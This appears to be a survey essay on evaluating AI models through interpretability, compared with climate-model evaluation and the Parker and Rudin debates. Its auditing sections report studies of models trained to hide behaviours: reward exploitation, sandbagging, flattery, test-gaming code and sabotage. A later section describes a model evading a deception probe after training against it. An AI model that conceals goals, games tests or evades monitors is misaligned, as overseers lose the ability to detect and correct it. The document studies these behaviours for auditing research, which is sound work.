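Relevance patching refines the gradient calculation. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into words, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model computes its output.

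When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked better than any tool. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by about 2 points in two of the three conditions.

The gains were small partly because ten answers reveal little about a complicated rule. A rule that uses three fields divides the inputs into eight groups. If the groups are about equally common, the chance that ten random inputs miss a given group is (7/8)¹⁰, or 26 per cent. With four fields and 16 groups, it is 52 per cent. Even an agent that knew which fields mattered would therefore have had to guess for many inputs. Relevance patching helped much more with identifying the fields. This was measured by an F1 score, which penalises both missed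 fields and wrongly named ones. In the first condition, relevance patching raised the agents' score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. For one scenario, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from whether a field was part of the rule. The share was 56 per cent for relevance patching and 19 per cent for plain gradients, but at most about 2 per cent for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so they reflected what the network had read more than what it had used.

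The gradient results look more modest beside those of a simple program that had no access to internals but assumed the rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1 per cent in the first condition and 78.5 per cent in the third, so knowing the form of the rule was nearly as useful as having the best internal tool.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and three of four human teams detected the objective. In the other, Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform on purpose, and black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

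Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that get around this limit by playing the game of Marks and colleagues repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

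*AuditBench* is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one was right.

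| Additional tool | Needs internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were black-box methods in which a second language model generated a wide range of prompts. Steering towards honesty made the agent worse, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

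The value of internal access depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it and others from example conversations. To make the models conceal it, the researchers either showed them only good examples of not confessing or also penalised confessions. The table gives the average effect of the five white-box tools:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment taught by good examples only | Confessions also penalised |
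|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | About +1 point | −3.8 points |

Even where white-box tools helped, the best black-box tools helped more. In one group of models, which argued against AI regulation, some had learned the behaviour from documents and the concealment from good examples. For these, an agent with chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded 8 times, and with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations) 14 times. But with two of the black-box tools it succeeded 15 times. Without the chat-and-prompt comparison, the elicitation confounder would have made these results look like a clear win for interpretability.

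Sometimes a tool found the right evidence, but the agent did not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. The agent in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better with the same evidence.

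Behavioural evidence alone can be enough to identify a saboteur that doesn't hide what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest examples were hard to pick out among thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, so the result is much weaker evidence about models that try to avoid it.

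### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools on odd behaviours that language models show without special training. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained code in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

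The researchers drew questions with measured answers from thousands of such investigations. A second AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it changed the rate by no more than 15.

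Some agents could also read the target model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of these tools improved the agents' predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and attempts to make the tools more useful did not change it. The result is more convincing because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and so had little reason to want them to fail.

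The tools did pick up relevant information. In the code example, one description suggested that the model was representing a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, and this helped the agent. But other outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. Tool outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see these in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the real causes.

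This affects how to read the internal evidence in system cards. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims like this as suggestive when they rest on tool outputs. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from reading the conversation alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

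The negative result may not extend to deception. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model that is deceiving a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has recognised a test, even if this doesn't help predict the effect of a particular edit.

### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one compares what each study asked:

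| Study | What the tester knew beforehand | What the tester had to predict | Use of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | How the network solves the task | Whether an answer is correct | Swapping states |
| Zhong and colleagues | Ten answers and the names of the fields | Answers to new inputs | Reading only |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | That some behaviour might be hidden | What the behaviour is | Reading and steering |
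| Karvonen and colleagues | The behaviour and a possible cause | Whether removing the cause changes it | Reading only |

Huang and colleagues tested whether a known mechanism was working, while the other three studies tested whether a tool could help someone discover an unknown one, so both results can be right. Similarly, scientists could quickly test the cap on ice crystals in the climate model CESM2 once they suspected it, but working out which of the model's formulas to suspect was harder.

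Karvonen and colleagues prohibited agents from changing the prompt or the activations, because an agent that could do so could come close to measuring the answer instead of predicting it. Their result is therefore little evidence about swaps and ablation.

Studies disagree on how much interpretability tools help uncover hidden goals. Anthropic found them key in 2025, while Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2026 that black-box tools were better. The training method may explain some of the difference. In the 2026 study, white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents, a method Sheshadri and colleagues modelled on the work of Marks and colleagues. Anthropic's result also comes from a single model, so the broader study by Sheshadri and colleagues deserves more weight.

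Sparse autoencoders gave more consistent results, with little or no average benefit in all three studies that looked for unknown rules, behaviours or causes, despite a few individual successes. Only gradient methods reliably helped in *Pando*. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested them, so it is not yet known whether their advantage extends to large models or natural behaviour.

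### From planted rules to large models

A planted rule gives AI researchers a case with a known answer, as a perfect-model test does for climate scientists. It also has the same weakness, because a tool that works on planted rules may not work on mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are still informative because a tool that fails on small models, with short rules and a prompt that names every relevant field, is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. This is plausible but not certain. The sparse autoencoders they used came from earlier work on the original Gemma models and might have no feature for a rule that someone planted later. A large model may also represent an important concept, such as deception, more distinctly than a small model represents an arbitrary rule about cars.

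Positive results on planted behaviours need at least as much caution. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of a network's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports that the resulting weight changes are concentrated in a few directions. An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the modified model and examine the difference. There may be no such original for a habit that developed gradually throughout training.

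One remedy is to plant the same behaviour in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and trust only the tools that work in every case. A perfect-model test on many different climate models follows the same reasoning. Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers can also study natural behaviour and rerun the model under altered conditions to get the true answer. So far this has worked for behaviours that appear often enough to measure in 30 responses. Sabotage that occurs once in a million conversations would need a different design.

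## Arguments over when mechanism should count

These experiments test particular tools, but they don't settle when an evaluator needs to know how a model works. O'Loughlin and colleagues think understanding a model's components is the stronger basis for trust. Others think outputs are enough wherever someone can check them. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a model need only be adequate for a stated purpose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

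### Knowing which part is responsible

O'Loughlin and colleagues mainly argue that knowing what a component does is useful in practice, because a scientist can then work out what would happen if conditions changed and see what to repair when the model fails.

They give the example of low clouds. In 2001, the IPCC could not say whether changes in clouds would amplify or dampen global warming, citing the poor simulation of the air near the surface. Modellers then improved the formulas for this layer. Grenier and Bretherton, for instance, included how cloud tops lose heat and so stir the air below. By 2021, the IPCC had high confidence that changes in clouds would add to the warming. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the better formulas part of the credit.

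O'Loughlin and colleagues also answer the objection that, instead of looking for responsible components, researchers could test the methods that attribute an output to parts of the input. A test could check, for example, whether an attribution stays stable when the input changes slightly. They reply that such tests only use one relation between inputs and outputs to make sense of another. This seems right if the aim is to diagnose a fault, but people can also have good reason to trust a result without knowing how a model produced it.

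### Results that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

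- The formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, is correct.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written independently in different programming languages, accept the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports running a second, independently written checker, which found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on. He was also writing a guide for human readers, which by 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they had a full account they could read.

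Nobody had to examine Claude's activations to establish this. The checkers would have rejected an invalid step whether it came from sound reasoning, a shortcut or a lucky guess. People still have to trust the statement and the checkers, but both are far smaller than the proof. The statement needs particular care because a checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Weather forecasts are checkable in a weaker sense. Forecasters wait, compare the forecast with the weather and build up a record, but that record is only a sample. If a model has produced *n* independent forecasts without a serious failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record (at the 95 per cent level) satisfies

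$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 365 forecasts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.8 per cent, or about three failures a year. Consecutive days also have similar weather, so a year of forecasts contains less evidence than 365 independent ones. And a year of forecasts tests a model only in the conditions that occurred. Kelp and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI weather models did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes.

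It also matters whether people can check an output before relying on it. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that BreezoMeter's model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad. The prediction was easy to check, but a check would have come too late for anyone who had already gone outside. A mathematician, by contrast, can run the Lean checkers before using the theorem.

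### Adequate for which purpose

Parker distinguishes two senses in which a model can be adequate. It is adequate in one instance if using it achieved the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever certain users apply it in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Lean check establishes adequacy in one instance, for a single proof. Concluding that Claude's next unchecked argument will be valid would require adequacy for a type of use, which the check doesn't establish.

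Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on more than how well it represents the world. Parker gives the example of equations that are very accurate but too complex for their users to learn anything from. Similarly, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is adequate for establishing that the hypothesis is true, but not yet for explaining why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

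Parker describes four ways to gather evidence of adequacy:

- An evaluator can look at how someone built the model. A climate model whose ocean has no currents, for instance, cannot show how currents will change.
- An evaluator can test the model's components against observations or other benchmarks.
- A direct test tries the model on a sample of the intended uses, such as a set of wind power forecasts.
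- An indirect test tries it on something similar. Nobody wants to wait for a reactor accident to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, so scientists might test it on other materials in other places. This is weak evidence if the land around the reactor is more complex.

Climate projections rule out direct tests, because scientists run models for several possible futures and at most one will happen.

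Parker differs most clearly from O'Loughlin and colleagues on compensating errors. A model might predict well because all its errors are small, or because large errors reliably cancel. In the second case, a large error in one component is not evidence that the model is inadequate. But an evaluator has to know when the errors will cancel, which usually requires knowing something about the mechanism. In the old Met Office model, the errors in the northern winds stopped cancelling when someone used a finer grid.

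Parker also allows a purpose to include getting the mechanism right. Someone might want a prediction that is correct "for roughly the right reasons", in which case cancelling errors would count as a failure. So in her view, how much mechanism matters depends on what the user wants and on which tests are possible.

The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* treats the handling of CMIP6's hot models as an example of this approach, because scientists gave some of them less weight when projecting future warming but not for some other variables.

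The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that the approach is useful for climate models, because it is often unclear whether they can predict long-term changes within a stated margin of error. Parker replies that evaluators can then consider an easier purpose, such as showing what might happen instead of what will. This is reasonable if scientists state the new purpose openly, but a developer could abuse it by narrowing the purpose until the model passes. Developers of general-purpose AI models have the opposite problem, because they cannot list all the users, methods and circumstances of use in advance.

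### Building interpretable models from the start

Rudin objects to the common practice of training a black box and then building a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and users may not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always predicts the original's output may use different information to do so.

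Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of three rules applies:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
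- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by looking for the model *f* that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

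With *λ* = 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least 1 percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

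Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Because this is very hard to prove, the stricter version would come close to a ban on black boxes. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take much more computation and expertise to build, and that her rule could discourage useful products if governments applied it too broadly.

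Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and prior offences. Language models are a much harder case. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to extend the approach to them with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Before the model chooses a word, it expresses its internal state partly in terms of concepts with human-readable labels, from a library of more than 33,000. In simplified form, the score for a word *y* is

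$$\ell_y=\sum_k a_k\,(c_k\cdot w_y)+u\cdot w_y$$

where *a*<sub>k</sub> is the strength of concept *k*, *c*<sub>k</sub> is its direction, *w*<sub>y</sub> is the direction for the word and *u* is everything the labelled concepts don't cover. Suppose "dose" scores 4.0, of which 2.0 comes from a concept for medicine, 0.5 from one for formal writing and 1.5 from *u*. Removing the medicine concept at this step lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

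Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models differed in other ways. Madsen and colleagues also trained models of several sizes with and without the concepts, and found that including them reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with model size.

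This is good evidence against the idea that making a language model interpretable must make it much less capable. But the equation covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers, which contain most of the parameters, computed that medicine was relevant. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a related limitation. A person can inspect any step, and each one follows simple rules, but there are too many to take in.

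Rudin's objection to explanations also applies more to some interpretability methods than to others. It fits sparse autoencoders well, because a sparse autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the first. It applies less to swapping an internal state, which changes the original network itself, though researchers can still misinterpret the result.

### Can interacting parts be judged separately?

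In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that complex climate models make analytic understanding "either extremely difficult or even impossible". Analytic understanding is the ability to identify how much each part of a model contributes to its successes and failures. O'Loughlin and colleagues have to answer this objection, as does anyone who wants to interpret a trained network.

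They give three reasons. First, the parts interact while the model runs, so its behaviour is not a combination of results that each part produced separately. They call this interaction fuzzy modularity. Second, programmers add kludges, inelegant fixes that work in the current model but that perhaps nobody fully understands. Third, later code comes to depend on earlier code, which makes the earlier code hard to replace. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that parameterization, tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable, so complex models tend to become less modular during development.

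An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose modellers replace both the cloud formula and the land formula in a model, and its climate sensitivity (in °C) changes as follows:

| | Old land formula | New land formula |
|---|---|---|
| Old cloud formula | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| New cloud formula | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The two changes together add 1.0°C. If the modellers replace the land formula first, the clouds seem responsible for all of it. If they replace the cloud formula first, the clouds seem responsible for 0.2°C and the land for 0.8°C. The Shapley rule averages the two orders and assigns 0.6°C to the clouds and 0.4°C to the land, but this split is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

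O'Loughlin gives three replies. First, Lenhard and Winsberg themselves accept that scientists have traced some errors. Second, they leave it unclear what would count as identifying a part's contribution, so they could answer any successful diagnosis by saying that the part caused the fault only in combination with the rest of the model. Third, their argument is about single models, but their examples come from comparisons of many models, and the failures they cite might have happened because knowledge about the models was scattered among many groups. O'Loughlin adds that modellers do sometimes rewrite large parts of the code.

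These replies are convincing against the claim that diagnosis is impossible. The conference abstract *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether holism prevents scientists from repairing overly sensitive climate models piece by piece. The repair of CESM2's ice formulas, described earlier, shows that such repairs are sometimes possible. But the table supports a weaker version of the objection. Modellers can find out what happens when they replace one part and keep everything else fixed, which is often enough for a repair. They can't assume that the result will stay the same after someone changes another part. The same applies to neural networks, where further training may change what a unit does.

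### Three standards for an interpretation

Lee and colleagues set out what a claim about a network's internals must satisfy before evaluators rely on it:

- It must be falsifiable, so that a test could show it to be wrong. "This unit is involved in gender" is too vague. "Fixing this unit at its average will change the gender in most of these 100 translations" can fail.
- It must be reproducible. Researchers should find the same mechanism in repeated runs, after small changes to the input and on data unlike the original examples.
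- It must be predictive, meaning that it specifies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet tested.

They connect each standard to a use. A falsifiable claim helps developers repair a known failure, a reproducible one helps them detect a bad mechanism behind a good answer, and a predictive one helps them anticipate new failures. The first two standards are not enough, because both readings of the unit in the earlier translation example could meet them, and only the readings' different predictions can decide between them.

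Models could often pass some language tests after seeing only one of two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models given both sentences did not necessarily use the same shortcut, although it was natural to suspect that they did.

Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods as follows. The attention row covers displays of how much weight a network gives to different parts of its input.

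| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a method's rating could differ from one claim to another. The table omits the most promising case described earlier, in which Huang and colleagues used a verified mechanism to predict errors on unfamiliar prompts. Concept bottlenecks also fall short, even though developers build them to be interpretable. Developers who label a component in advance must still test whether the label still fits on new data.

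Climate science has not always met these standards either. The constraint based on temperature swings made a clear, falsifiable prediction, but researchers largely failed to reproduce it in the next generation of models.

### Four differences between the fields

| | Climate models | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Components | People write most of them for a known task | Training produces most of them |
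| Correct process | Physics supplies many of the rules | For most tasks, nobody has agreed on one |
| Observations of the process | Instruments measure many of the quantities | Nothing in nature corresponds to an activation |
| Response to testing | The model runs the same equations | The model may recognise the test |

These contrasts are not absolute. Climate models contain tuned numbers and poorly understood fixes, and people chose some parts of neural networks, such as the Fourier transform that caused trouble at the poles. But a climate modeller can usually start from what a component is meant to do and check whether it does that, while an interpretability researcher often has to find out whether a component has a single purpose.

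Physics is also only a partial guide to the correct process in a climate model. For AI, people sometimes agree on which processes are unacceptable even when they can't agree on the best one. Lee and colleagues note that regulations can forbid certain decisions from depending on protected characteristics. An evaluator could look for that dependence without a complete theory of how a model should assess a loan application.

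AI researchers can record every activation in a network exactly, an advantage over oceanographers, who have too few measurements of deep currents. But even a complete record doesn't show what the network should have done.

An AI model's ability to recognise tests adds a problem to Parker's account of indirect testing. When scientists test a dispersal model away from the reactor, they can compare the test site with the reactor site and judge how much the differences matter. But an AI model may behave differently because it recognises the test, so two prompts of the same difficulty and subject could produce different behaviour if one looks artificial.

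### When a process measure becomes a training target

Once developers can measure a model's internal process, they may want to train the model to score well on that measure. But a measure tends to become less reliable when people aim at it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. Rudin argues that a well-designed measure can avoid this problem. If a credit score accurately reflects creditworthiness, people can raise their score only by becoming more creditworthy. Few measures of a network's internals, however, are that closely tied to what developers want.

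Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000, and a probe on its activations flags 90 of them and no honest ones. Developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, and the number of flags falls to 9. The model might now give only 10 deceptive answers, 9 of which the probe flags. Or it might still give 100, but with activations changed so that the probe misses 91 of them. Since both cases produce 9 flags, the developers need evidence they did not use in training to tell which one occurred.

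The cloud networks described earlier show a milder version of this. A penalty for breaking conservation laws worked less well in a warmer climate, while built-in laws still held. When developers can build in exactly the property they want, a network can't score well on a measure of that property without having it. This works for conservation of energy because people can write it as an equation, which nobody can yet do for honesty.

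Steerling-8B lies between these cases. Madsen and colleagues report that larger versions predict concept labels more accurately and separate labelled from unlabelled information more cleanly. Concept models of this general kind are trained to do both, so the improvement partly reflects the training objective. Changing a concept and checking whether the text changes as expected is a more demanding test, especially with concepts and prompts that the developers did not use while building the model.

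Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some process measures out of training, as some climate groups keep past warming out of their tuning. The measures they hold back should differ in kind from those used in training, because two probes fitted to the same staged examples of deception could easily fail in the same cases.

### What better tools and access could change

Some of these disagreements are about access. COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Kelp and colleagues point out that nobody can independently examine the physics of an AI weather model without its weights and training details. By contrast, Alpöge published the whole proof, and dozens of people had compiled it by the next day.

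Better tools could narrow other gaps. Researchers may learn to identify more of the components that training produces, or train networks whose components are easier to identify. Mathematicians may turn the Lean proof into one they can follow. Testers can make their tests more realistic, or study real use, where there is no test for a system to recognise. But any harm may already have happened by the time they study real use, a drawback that the BreezoMeter case illustrates.

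Even with better tools, people would still have to choose the standard for judging an activation, for example by specifying which methods are permitted or forbidden. Better measurements also will not produce a single correct way to divide an effect among interacting parts.

Parker disagrees with O'Loughlin and colleagues less than it first appears. Parker defines what a model has to achieve, and O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a strong kind of evidence that it will. When nobody can test the intended use directly, Parker would want that evidence too. They would still disagree about two models known to be equally reliable for a purpose, one with sound components and one whose errors always cancel. Parker would consider both adequate unless the purpose includes being right for the right reasons. O'Loughlin and colleagues would have more reason to trust the model with sound components, particularly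 if it were later used for another purpose.
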